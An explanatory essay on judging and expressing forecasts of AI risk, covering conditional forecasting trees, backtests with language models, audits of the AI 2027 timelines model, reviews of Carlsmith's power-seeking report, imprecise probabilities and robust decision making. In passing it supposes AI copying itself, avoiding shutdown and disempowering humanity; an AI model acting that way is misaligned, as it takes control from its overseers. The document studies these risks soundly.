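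In another example, a sceptic puts the risk at 1%. A crux with a 20% chance of coming true would raise that estimate to 3.37% if it did and lower it to 0.41% if it didn't. By the same measure, learning how the crux turned out would be about 9% as valuable as knowing the answer. With squared errors, as in the Brier score, it would be only 1.4% as valuable. At least half of the participants in each group had a crux that was 5–10% or more as valuable as knowing the answer.

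One of the best questions for narrowing the groups' disagreement was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to reduce the gap between a typical pair of participants' forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

It is hard for any single question to do much better. People's current forecasts already reflect what they expect to see, so the gap should shrink only if the two sides disagree about how likely the early event is. Suppose a sceptic would put the risk at 3% if METR found dangerous abilities and 0.5% if it didn't. The sceptic gives the finding a 20% chance, which makes their current estimate 1%. A concerned person who gives the finding a 60% chance expects the sceptic to move to 2% on average, a rise of only one percentage point despite their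 large disagreement about the finding.

Much of the disagreement was about what happens after 2030. Both groups thought that AI better than people at nearly all economically important mental work would probably exist by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. Another informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Changing a forecast because peers have changed theirs may be a sensible way to learn from them, but it also lets a shared error persist.

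A conditional tree combines several cruxes. The first question has two possible answers, each leading to a different next question, and every path ends in a probability for the final outcome. In the concerned participant's example, the risk is 29.7% if the crux doesn't come true. A second question on that branch might have a 25% chance of an answer that raises the risk to 60% and a 75% chance of one that lowers it to 19.6%, so the weighted average is still 29.7%. The Forecasting Research Institute has used AI experts' forecasts to build a tree meant to be as informative as possible about AI risk.

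A tree requires forecasters to say in advance what would change their minds, and lets others score them on the early questions. It can't show whether the forecasters are right about how those questions relate to a catastrophe. If METR finds dangerous abilities by 2030 and the sceptic moves to 3%, the sceptic has updated as promised, but 3% may still be far too low or too high.

### Replaying the past

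Researchers can also test a forecasting method on questions that have already been resolved. People remember too much history for this to work well, so researchers use language models as the forecasters, ideally on questions resolved after the models' training data end.

In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system for such tests from 1,568 settled questions on the prediction market Polymarket and 18.8 million news articles. A model forecasts each question at several past dates and can search only articles dated up to then. On 230 questions that opened and closed between March and June 2026, the ability to search improved the Brier scores of all 12 models tested, but none beat the market prices recorded at the time. The best model scored 0.546 and the market 0.498 (lower is better). Most of these questions had more than two possible answers, so the scores can't be compared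 with those for yes-or-no questions.

The greatest danger is that the outcome leaks into the test. If a newspaper updates a story but leaves the old date on it, the model may read the answer. Ye and colleagues checked publication dates, screened the questions for leaks and stopped the forecasts at least two days before each question closed. The model's training data is harder to check because companies often don't say exactly what it included.

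Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues stored research that an AI agent had done in October 2025, so that models tested later would not see newer search results (*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, 2026). When Google released Gemini 3 Pro near the end of the year, they gave it the stored research and told it that the date was still October. It scored 0.134 on 1,499 questions, better than GPT-5's 0.149. The stored research makes the comparison fairer, but Gemini could still have had an advantage if its training data included news from after October.

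These tests cover weeks or months. For a thirty-year test with a model trained only on old texts, researchers would have to exclude misdated web pages and modern introductions to old books. The choice of questions could also hint at what happened later. If someone in 2026 asks a model with 1980s knowledge whether the Soviet Union will break up, the question suggests that a breakup is worth asking about. Researchers could instead use questions written at the time, such as those Tetlock asked in 1988.

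Paleka and colleagues point out that some questions have no suitable past version, such as questions about a pandemic like COVID-19 before 2020. History also happened only once, so we can't tell from the outcome whether a model that gave the Soviet Union a 10% chance of collapsing by 1992 was wrong or the collapse really was unlikely.

Replaying a computer game can make it possible to judge forecasts of rare events. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes how the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a free strategy game in which players build rival civilisations. Researchers can save a game, replay it many times from the same point and see how often each outcome occurs. In 1,000 replays, an event should happen about four times if a forecast of 0.4% is right, and about thirty times if a forecast of 3% is right.

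Researchers can also change one thing in the saved game and see what difference it makes. Real-life conditional forecasts don't provide this information. A forecaster who believes that masks save lives might still expect more deaths from a disease if a government requires masks than if it doesn't, because governments are more likely to require them when a disease is spreading fast. Researchers can use Freeciv to test whether AI systems distinguish what is likely to happen if a condition holds from what the condition causes. In an earlier test by the institute, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, which is a reason for caution about using them to build conditional trees.

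Alexander accepts that Freeciv is easier to forecast than the real world. But he thinks the difference in difficulty between ordinary, conditional and causal questions might be similar in both, which would make the game useful for early results. The game is less suited to testing forecasts of unprecedented events, because its rules limit which technologies civilisations can discover, and a forecaster can learn those rules in advance.

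## Judging research whose conclusions cannot yet be checked

Readers of a report about AI in 2070, and funders deciding whether to pay for the next one, usually have no resolved forecasts to score and must judge the report itself. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) asked a small group of experts what the field should study, and the experts ranked how to validate partly unresolved forecasts among their highest priorities. For now, a reader can ask whether the report states its assumptions, how much the result depends on them, which parts can be checked today, whether a hostile critic has examined the work, and whether it would still be useful if its conclusion were wrong.

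### Stated assumptions

In 2017 Muehlhauser wrote guidelines at Open Philanthropy for what he called reasoning transparency, which means writing so that readers can tell how much to change their minds. He asked authors to open with a summary that links to the supporting sections, and to identify the considerations that matter most to the conclusion. For each major claim, he asked them to state their confidence and the kind of support they have, such as a study they examined closely, one they skimmed, an expert opinion they couldn't assess, or an intuition. He also recommended quoting sources with page numbers and publishing data and code.

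Under these guidelines, "automating AI research will take three years" might become "my guess is three years, based on talking to four engineers, and I haven't looked for data". This shows readers which claims are guesses, but it doesn't make the guesses more accurate, and readers may trust an author too much because the author is candid.

Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI gave a probability for each of its six premises, so reviewers could say exactly where they disagreed. Open Philanthropy asked for reviews, and *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains those of 12 people, two of whom Carlsmith added later. The table compares some of their figures with his. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

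| Reviewer | People can build such AI by 2070 | Safe versions are much harder to build | Humanity permanently loses power | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 75% | 95% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 75% | 80% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 50% | 12% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 40% | 40% | 5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 30% | 75% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 40% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |

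The AI safety researcher Nate Soares gave the highest overall figure, more than 77%. It was nearly four million times the lowest, from the philosopher David Thorstad. The median of the 12 was about 3%, close to Carlsmith's 5%, but the reviewers disagreed too widely for this to be much reassurance. An anonymous computer scientist was over 99% sure that people could build such AI by 2070 and still put the risk below 0.001%.

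Dividing a forecast into a list of premises can also influence the estimate. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares calls the report clear and well-reasoned but thinks Carlsmith's 5% estimate is much too low. Lifland argues in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that listing the steps towards a catastrophe may have biased Carlsmith, the reviewers and readers towards low numbers. He would rather ask what it takes to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the six premises multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate is 65%. If the list did lower the estimates, comparing the reviewers' answers would not reveal it, because they all used the same list.

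### How much the assumptions matter

An author can test an assumption by changing it and seeing how much the result changes. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), titotal, a computational physicist, read the code of the original timelines model behind *AI 2027*, rebuilt its equations, and found that it had not been tested enough in this way. The model estimated when a company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that does the work of its best programmers much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two versions extrapolated METR's time horizons.

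The forecasters gave about 40% probability to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take:

$$4.5\times(1+0.9+0.9^2+\cdots)=\frac{4.5}{1-0.9}=45\text{ months}$$

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length. As titotal pointed out, an AI on this curve that could only do nanosecond-long tasks in 2025 could do trillion-year tasks before the end of 2029. When a Reddit user cut the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035.

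The 10% figure was one of the most influential numbers in the model, but the modelers never varied it in their simulations. Even when modelers do vary a number, they may choose a range that hides the problem. The model's second version used RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, and the modelers had to guess the highest score AI would ever reach. They guessed 2.0, tried values from 1.75 to 2.25, and reported that the forecast hardly changed. But the forecast depended on AI reaching a score of 1.5, and every ceiling they tried was above that. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach the required score. The modelers had reasons to expect high scores, but varying the ceiling within this range did not test that expectation.

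Varying an equation's parameters also can't show that the equation has the wrong form. titotal fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three parameters, and both matched it about equally well. One predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other predicted a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend using the 11 available data points. They put the arrival of the superhuman coder anywhere from mid-2026 to never.

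### Checking the parts

Most reports about the distant future contain claims about the past or the near future, which readers can check. For example, titotal ran the model backwards and found that one of its equations implied AI progress was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. One of the forecasters had separately estimated that AI tools had sped up progress by only 3–30%.

titotal also compared the write-up with the code. The write-up described fitting a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. A graph that the authors shared as a rough picture of their forecast had not come from the model at all. Its caption had each doubling getting 15% easier instead of 10%. People who saw a new AI system land on that line and took it as support for the model were mistaken.

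Near-term forecasts are most useful when forecasters explain them. In the exercise on 2025 benchmarks, participants' forecasts were accurate except on the hacking test, and Epoch AI used their written reasons to work out why. Some had assumed the test would stay hard instead of extrapolating from its existing trend. Others had expected companies to be more reluctant to report high scores.

But checking one part of an argument may not help us judge the rest. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Thorstad both gave Carlsmith's first premise a probability of 75%. If the AI that premise describes appeared tomorrow, both would have been right to expect it, but their estimates of the risk would still differ by a factor of about half a million.

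### Inviting criticism

A critic who suspects that a report is wrong will usually look harder than a friendly reader. The AI Futures Project offered payments for criticism and gave $500 each to two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson. Its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* acknowledges a bug in the equation for research speed-ups. Fixing that bug alone moved the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. Fixing everything the two critics had found, along with a few smaller problems, moved Lifland's median in the simpler version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

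The group kept the accelerating curve. It argues that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, and that the horizon could become infinite in finite time only if the doublings sped up. It also thinks very long tasks require similar skills, so going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks should be easier than going from one minute to two. These are reasonable arguments for some acceleration, but they don't support any particular rate. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Mowshowitz welcomed the substance of the audit but thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a fit to past data.

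An audit can find mistakes in an argument without showing that the conclusion is wrong. By November 2026 the group's forecasters expected AI to surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027 unless developers slowed down. If they are right, the faulty model's date of August 2027 will be closer than the corrected date of November 2029, and the bug will have partly cancelled out other errors in the model. But titotal was still right to report the bug, since nobody in 2025 could have known that it offset other errors.

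Other forecasts have contained errors just as large. The AI Futures Project reports that correcting a mistake in a later model by Davidson moved its median date for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030. Kokotajlo found that a forecast by Ted Sanders of OpenAI assumed that running transformative AI would take 100 million to 10 billion times as much computation as running GPT-4, and he considered this far too much.

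Criticism also has to reach someone willing to act on it. Yudkowsky later complained that his criticism of Cotra's biological anchors report had made roughly no difference to Open Philanthropy.

Some funders have offered prizes for arguments that change their forecasts. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, estimated a 20% chance of AGI by 2043 and a 60% chance by 2100. If AGI arrived by 2070, it put the chance of an existential catastrophe from losing control of it at 15%. It offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for work that changed these estimates enough. FTX collapsed in November, before the fund had awarded anything, and Open Philanthropy ran a contest with $225,000 in prizes the following year. One entry multiplied a chain of probabilities, each between 16% and 95%, and got less than a 1% chance of cheap, general AI by 2043.

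The Future Fund was right to publish its estimates, because critics then knew what they had to refute. But a funder that judges a contest over its own estimates is deciding whether it has been proved wrong. The Future Fund had planned to reduce this problem by also using a panel of superforecasters as judges.

### Who reviews and who pays

Open Philanthropy had a stake in Carlsmith's conclusion because it was already funding work on AI risk. It employed him, asked for the reviews and later paid for 21 more reviews from superforecasters. Carlsmith wrote in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that it gave his own "rough, unstable" views, not his employer's. Under the instructions in Aschenbrenner's *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), Carlsmith would see reviewers' answers by default, but reviewers could send private comments to Open Philanthropy.

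The range of answers shows that Open Philanthropy did not pick only people who agreed with it. But many of the reviewers were philosophers or already worked on AI risk, and one reader was surprised by the lack of mainstream machine-learning researchers. Reviewers with similar backgrounds can miss the same mistake. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 50% chance of spotting an error. If they work independently, all five will miss it about 3% of the time. If there is also a 30% chance that they all share the mistaken belief and so can't spot it, all five will miss it about 32% of the time.

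Social pressure can also affect researchers. One critic suspected that Cotra and Carlsmith had kept their early estimates moderate because stronger claims would have sounded strange, and noted that both later shifted their views in the same direction as the people around them. Their views would probably also have shifted this way if everyone was responding to the same evidence.

The public pays more attention to forecasts with striking dates. Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website within a few weeks, and a scenario called "Some Time Between 2027 and 2060" would probably have attracted fewer. Critics benefit from strong titles too, and Mowshowitz thought titotal could have left the word "bad" out of the title of a critique.

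### Usefulness if the conclusion is wrong

The AI Futures Project compares its work to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which can prepare officers even if a real war unfolds differently. It also argues that people can't avoid making assumptions about AI. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, has to guess whether AGI will arrive before the degree pays off. The group thinks a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

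titotal replies that precise-looking forecasts make people overconfident, and that some have based life decisions on this one. titotal recommends plans that work under extreme uncertainty. The group agrees, but adds that such plans should also work if AGI comes soon.

Publishing the code made the model useful even to people who rejected its main assumption. *The practical value of flawed models*, which praises titotal's audit, describes an earlier run of the simulation with the chance of the accelerating curve set to about zero. Similarly, Thorstad could use Carlsmith's premises to explain why he thought the risk was negligible.

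This is the easiest criterion to abuse, because nearly any author can say that their work starts a useful conversation. A reader could instead look for one decision that the report would improve even if its forecast date were wrong by twenty years. The reader also has to weigh possible benefits against harm, such as the harm to someone who gives up a career because of a forecast with a bug in it.

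### Comparing methods

A funder may also want to know which methods are worth paying for. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviews 67 published estimates covering 13 kinds of existential hazard. It rates each method from "very low" to "high" on four criteria: rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups, and usefulness for policy and communication.

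No method was best overall. The doomsday argument, which estimates how long humanity will last from how long it has existed or how many people have already lived, scored high on accessibility and very low on everything else. Beard and colleagues most wanted researchers to use the Delphi method and other structured ways of gathering expert judgment more often.

They also found that researchers often repeat weak estimates when better ones exist. One widely cited figure for supervolcanic eruptions is higher than most others, and many volcanologists consider it pessimistic. Even a clear method can give very different answers. Two groups used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory research on influenza, and their results differed by a factor of more than ten million.

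Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), replied that Beard and colleagues had set the threshold for existential risk at the collapse of civilisation, but most of the 67 estimates did not measure that. An estimate of the chance of nuclear war, for example, doesn't include the chance that civilisation would collapse afterwards. In GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, Baum also points out that the methods rated best for quality tended to be rated worst for accessibility. He adds that a number is worth producing only if it could change a decision. It wouldn't if a precaution has no downside, because people should then take the precaution however small the risk.

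In a rejoinder, *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), Beard and colleagues accepted a trade-off between rigour and accessibility but argued that researchers could easily improve both. This seems right, since researchers need no new method to choose the best existing estimate over the most familiar one.

### What the field lacks

RAND's April 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, found similar weaknesses in forecasts of AGI, including a lack of settled forecasts and too little independent checking. Single teams or individuals build most of the influential models, and other researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results or look for coding errors. titotal's audit, done in spare time, was an exception.

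The review also describes how tests used to measure AI progress become less useful over time. On MMLU, a test of expert knowledge, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, close to the expert score of about 90%. Later models have scored so close together that the test barely distinguishes them. AI systems may also have seen the questions beforehand. When researchers removed one of the answer options from MMLU questions, GPT-4 reproduced it 57% of the time.

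AI companies are sometimes involved in creating the tests used to measure their models. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a math test, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed to the test learned this only when OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. RAND wants governments and charities to pay for independent testing, and wants critics to examine influential models of AI's future as closely as they examine climate models.

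The review rates how robust different kinds of evidence are. It rates trends in computing power and investment "high", the continuation of scaling laws "medium", and specific dates for AGI "low". It also rates the general movement towards earlier dates "high", because surveys, prediction markets and models all show it. That last rating is probably too high, because the review itself warns that forecasters and AI companies share social networks, which can lead them to make the same errors.

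Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the review's text. The human authors disclose this and say they checked every reference, because the drafts sometimes cited papers that did not exist. Muehlhauser asked for this kind of openness. But RAND also recommends that forecasters be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and it used these three companies' models to draft its advice.

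### Has forecasting research earned its funding?

Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with grantmakers and researchers, have questioned how much money forecasting research receives. One critic argued that researchers need to show that their work had a good effect, not only that it informed a policy or someone's choice of career. The critic thought the case for funding depended almost entirely on AI, so forecasting should have to compete with other work on AI. The critic did not want to end all funding, and accepted that large organisations rely on combinations of models and expert judgment.

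The head of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that its work has influenced AI companies' safety policies and that it has advised senior US security officials, but that most of the details are confidential. In one public example, the institute's 2022 tournament helped persuade Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) to fund better AI benchmarks. Participants predicted that AI would soon master most existing benchmarks, and the results also showed that benchmark progress did little to explain why people disagreed about AI's effects. The head argued that the institute's work is a public good, like Our World in Data's statistics, with real benefits that are spread out and hard to measure.

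He also conceded that experts and superforecasters have often underestimated AI progress, that the institute is still trying to identify whom to trust, and that he is uncertain whether the research will have enough impact. He expects AI to make forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper. That would lower the cost of the research, but it would not show that the research improves anyone's decisions.

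The critics have the better case on the public evidence, since outsiders can't assess confidential successes. The successes may still be real, and the institute says it shares the details with its funders. Those funders could ask officials and companies to record their plans before seeing a forecast, then compare those plans with what they do afterwards. The funders could publish how often the forecasts changed a decision, even if the details stayed private.

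## Expressing uncertainty without a single probability

Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% may have strong evidence for that figure or almost none. Some researchers therefore think a single probability misstates what people know about such questions. They prefer to give a range, or separate figures for the evidence on each side. Others start from the decision and look for policies that would have tolerable results under very different probabilities.

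### What one number leaves out

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight proposed using "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they can't. A fire insurer faces risk, because it can count how many similar houses burned down last year. Forecasters have no such record of civilisations that built superhuman AI, so they can't measure the chance of surviving it in the same way. Economists now call this second kind Knightian uncertainty.

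A 50% chance of heads can describe a well-tested coin or one that nobody knows anything about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains that the two cases differ in the weight of the evidence (how much there is), not its balance (which way it points). A defender of single probabilities can reply that the difference shows up in how much the probability changes after another toss. Under Laplace's rule, one more head raises the probability only to 50.5% for a coin that has landed heads in 50 out of 100 tosses, but to 67% for an untossed coin. This is a good reply, but an audience that hears only "50%" still can't tell how much evidence is behind the number.

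Audiences may also misunderstand what a stated probability means. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* discusses an investment strategist who told CNBC it was 50/50 whether AI would destroy humanity by mid-century. The average viewer probably thought the strategist was estimating how likely the event was, rather than only expressing how confident they felt.

Many people treat known and unknown odds differently when they bet. In a problem Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, as if red were more likely. But they would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", as if blue were more likely. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. People seem to prefer the bets whose odds they know, which are one in three for red and two in three for "blue or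 yellow". Or they may suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the mix, which ordinary probabilities can account for.

### Ranges and sets

An imprecise probability is a set of probabilities, which people often summarise by its lowest and highest values. For Ellsberg's urn, the probability of red is exactly 1/3 and the probability of blue is anywhere from 0 to 2/3. The set is like a committee whose members each hold a precise view that fits the evidence. It contains more information than the range because it also shows how the probabilities of different colours are related. For example, every member who thinks there are no blue marbles also thinks there are 60 yellow ones.

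Ranges can also come from precise estimates. If two events have probabilities $p$ and $q$, and nobody knows how they are related, the chance of both is only known to lie between these limits:

$$\max(0,\ p+q-1)\ \le\ P(\text{both})\ \le\ \min(p,\ q)$$

If two steps each have a 70% chance of happening and we don't know how they are connected, the chance that both happen is between 40% and 70%. Multiplying gives 49%, which assumes that the steps are independent. With four such steps, multiplying gives 24%, but the possible range is 0% to 70%. Many step-by-step estimates of AI risk would look much less precise if forecasters reported this range whenever they didn't know how the steps were connected.

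### Belief and plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends a different pair of numbers, belief and plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

In Lohn's example, you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star and two are blank. Only one side definitely has a star, so your belief that the die will land on a star is 1/6. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6. If you had to give a single probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

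For AI risk, Lohn would record three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen ($C$), certainty that it won't ($N$), and ignorance ($I$). Belief is then $C$, plausibility is $C+I$, and Lohn calculates probability as $C/(C+N)$. The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Very different triplets can give the same probability:

| Triplet [C, N, I] | Belief in catastrophe | Plausibility | Probability |
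|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

One expert might claim to know everything relevant and think a catastrophe fairly unlikely. Another might know almost nothing and have slightly more evidence against a catastrophe than for one. A government might respond to the first expert by preparing for the danger and to the second by paying for research.

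The formula for probability is the weakest part of this scheme because it divides the ignorance in the same proportion as the evidence, however little evidence there is. An expert with some evidence for a catastrophe and none against it, such as [0.25, 0, 0.75], would get a probability of 100%. If we split the ignorance evenly instead, that expert gets 62.5%, and the second expert in the table gets 49.9% instead of 25%. The triplets are more informative than a probability, but converting them to one requires choosing how to divide the ignorance.

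Triplets could still help locate a disagreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' median risk was about 0.1% and the concerned group's was 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could in principle have had the same belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, with triplets of [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then have disagreed only about how strong the case against a catastrophe was. Lohn doesn't think this is what happened. The concerned group was impressed that more intelligent species had wiped out less intelligent ones, while the sceptics were impressed that sweeping changes tend to be slow, so the groups probably differed about the evidence on both sides.

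Lohn recommends still asking experts for probabilities, but also asking them how strong the evidence is for the event and how strong it is against. This takes little extra effort, but the answers would still be guesses. Lohn accepts that they might be less accurate than probabilities, which analysts have had more practice estimating.

### Combining experts who disagree

Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed the theory behind belief and plausibility in the 1960s and 1970s. It includes a method for combining sources, called Dempster's rule. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and 85% certain there won't be one, while another gives 20% and 80%. The rule multiplies every pair of answers. The experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20, or 0.03, and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80, or 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict, where one expert's answer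 contradicts the other's. Dempster's rule throws the conflict away and scales up the rest:

$$\frac{0.03}{1-0.29}=0.042$$

The combined figure of 4.2% is lower than either expert's because the rule treats the experts as independent sources, each with evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely. Yager's rule instead counts the conflict between their assessments as ignorance, which gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%.

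The results change much more if "15%" and "20%" have a different meaning. The table shows Lohn's calculations for three interpretations. In the third, an analyst places only 30% trust in each expert and treats the remaining 70% as ignorance.

| What the experts meant | Dempster: belief | Dempster: plausibility | Yager: belief | Yager: plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rest is ignorance | 32% | 100% | 32% | 100% |
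| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe | 4.2% | 4.2% | 3% | 32% |
| As above, but each expert is 30% reliable | 7.8% | 58% | 7.6% | 59% |

The same two answers can therefore produce a combined belief of 3% or 32%. This is a strong reason to ask experts what they mean, and a reason to distrust analysts who convert published probabilities without asking. Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence. When experts have read the same research, Lohn suggests a form of averaging, which gives a belief of 5.2% in the last case.

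Dempster's rule can give absurd results when sources conflict strongly. In a well-known example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% sure that it is concussion, and each gives the remaining 1% to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible, so the rule discards the 99.99% of the combined weight that conflicts and raises the tumour's share from 0.01% to 100%. If an optimist is 99% sure that AI will bring lasting prosperity, a pessimist is 99% sure that it will cause extinction, and each gives the remaining 1% to AI changing little, the rule likewise assigns 100% to that last outcome.

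The rule's arithmetic is defensible, because each doctor completely ruled out the other's diagnosis, which left only a tumour. If each had instead given 98% to their main diagnosis, 1% to a tumour and 1% to ignorance, the rule would give 49% each to meningitis and concussion and only 1.5% to a tumour. But since 1% ignorance from each doctor changes the result so much, the rule needs to be used carefully in a field where experts disagree as much as they do about AI. Yager's rule is safer here because it treats nearly all of the doctors' conflict as ignorance.

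### Finding policies that work in many futures

Robust decision making, a method developed at the RAND Corporation, starts with the available policies and considers probabilities late in the analysis. Lempert, Popper and Bankes designed it for deep uncertainty (*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, 2003), where people don't know, or can't agree on, how the world works, how likely different outcomes are, or how to value them.

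Analysts list the policies, the uncertainties and the goals of the people involved. They then build a computer model that can produce far more futures than anyone could write as scenarios, and run each policy through them. The computer searches for futures in which a promising policy fails, and people use the results to improve the policy or suggest another. They are looking for a robust policy, one that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures. Robust policies are often adaptive, with rules for changing course as people learn more.

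To compare policies, Lempert and colleagues use regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best policy for that future:

$$\text{Regret}(j,f)=\max_{j'}\ \text{Performance}(j',f)-\text{Performance}(j,f)$$

Here $j$ is the policy, $f$ is the future, and $j'$ runs through all the available policies. Suppose a government is deciding how to regulate the largest AI systems. The table gives each policy an invented score out of 100 in each of three futures, with its regret in brackets.

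| Policy | AI progress stalls | AI advances and is easy to control | AI advances and is hard to control | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 50 (0) | 100 (0) | 0 (70) | 70 |
| Require licences now | 35 (15) | 60 (40) | 70 (0) | 40 |
| Require reports now, and licences if warning signs appear | 45 (5) | 90 (10) | 50 (20) | 20 |

The adaptive policy in the last row has a largest regret of only 20, though it isn't the best policy in any of the three futures. A government that wanted to avoid serious mistakes could choose it without agreeing on how likely each future is.

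The rule of choosing the policy with the smallest maximum regret comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, and it has serious flaws. Suppose someone adds a fourth policy, a ban on large AI systems, which scores 10, 5 and 100 in the three futures. The ban has a maximum regret of 95, so a government following the rule would not choose it. But it raises the best score in the last future from 70 to 100, which increases the adaptive policy's maximum regret to 50. The government would now choose licensing, which has a maximum regret of 40, over the adaptive policy. A lobbyist could therefore change the government's choice by proposing a policy nobody wants. The rule can also give too much weight to one very unlikely disaster.

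Lempert and colleagues knew about such problems and didn't apply the rule mechanically. They tested their method on policies for economic growth and pollution in the twenty-first century. Fixed pollution targets looked good until a computer search found futures where cleaner growth was so expensive that the targets ruined poorer countries' economies. The team then tried a "Safety Valve" policy, which relaxed the targets if meeting them cost more than 1% of GDP. It had high regret in only 51 of 2,278 futures.

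Those 51 futures are about 2% of the total, but the team chose the futures to cover a wide range of possibilities, not by how likely they were, so 2% isn't the policy's chance of failing. The team instead asked how likely the bad futures would have to be to justify a different policy. Each would have to be nearly ten times as likely as each of the other futures, giving them a combined chance of roughly 18%. Lempert and colleagues considered their model too simple for real policy advice, but the result shows how the method can reduce a long list of uncertainties to one question that people can debate.

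*Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a forum post, proposes using these methods for AI, but a suitable model is hard to find. Lempert and colleagues warn that the method is most vulnerable when the set of futures isn't diverse enough, and nobody knows which possibilities a model of advanced AI would leave out. Adding more futures invites the objection, raised by a commenter on *Model Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty*, that the choice of futures is arbitrary. The reply was that there are systematic ways to select them, though these still require judgement.

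Some people working on AI policy have reasoned similarly without the computer models. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should prioritize avoiding strategic disaster, whatever course AGI takes, and keeping its long-term options open. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes a meeting where two members of Congress and outside experts discussed "no-regrets" actions on AGI. A literally no-regrets action would be at least as good as every alternative in every future. None of the policies in the table meets that standard, and few real policies would.

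### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians represent a person's uncertainty with precise probabilities and update them as evidence arrives. They object that anyone who makes a choice is acting as if they had accepted some odds. Suppose the table's first two futures are equally likely, and $q$ is the chance that AI advances and is hard to control. The average score is $75-75q$ with no new rules, $67.5-17.5q$ with the adaptive policy and $47.5+22.5q$ with licensing. The adaptive policy is therefore best only if $q$ is between 13% and 50%. A government that chooses it is acting as if $q$ were in that range, even if it never states a probability.

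Smallest-regret rules can select a policy that doesn't have the highest expected score under any odds. For example, with two possible futures, policy A might score 10 in the first and 0 in the second, policy B 0 and 10, and policy C 4 in both. Policy C has the smallest maximum regret, at 6. But whatever the odds, either A or B has an expected score of at least 5, compared with 4 for C.

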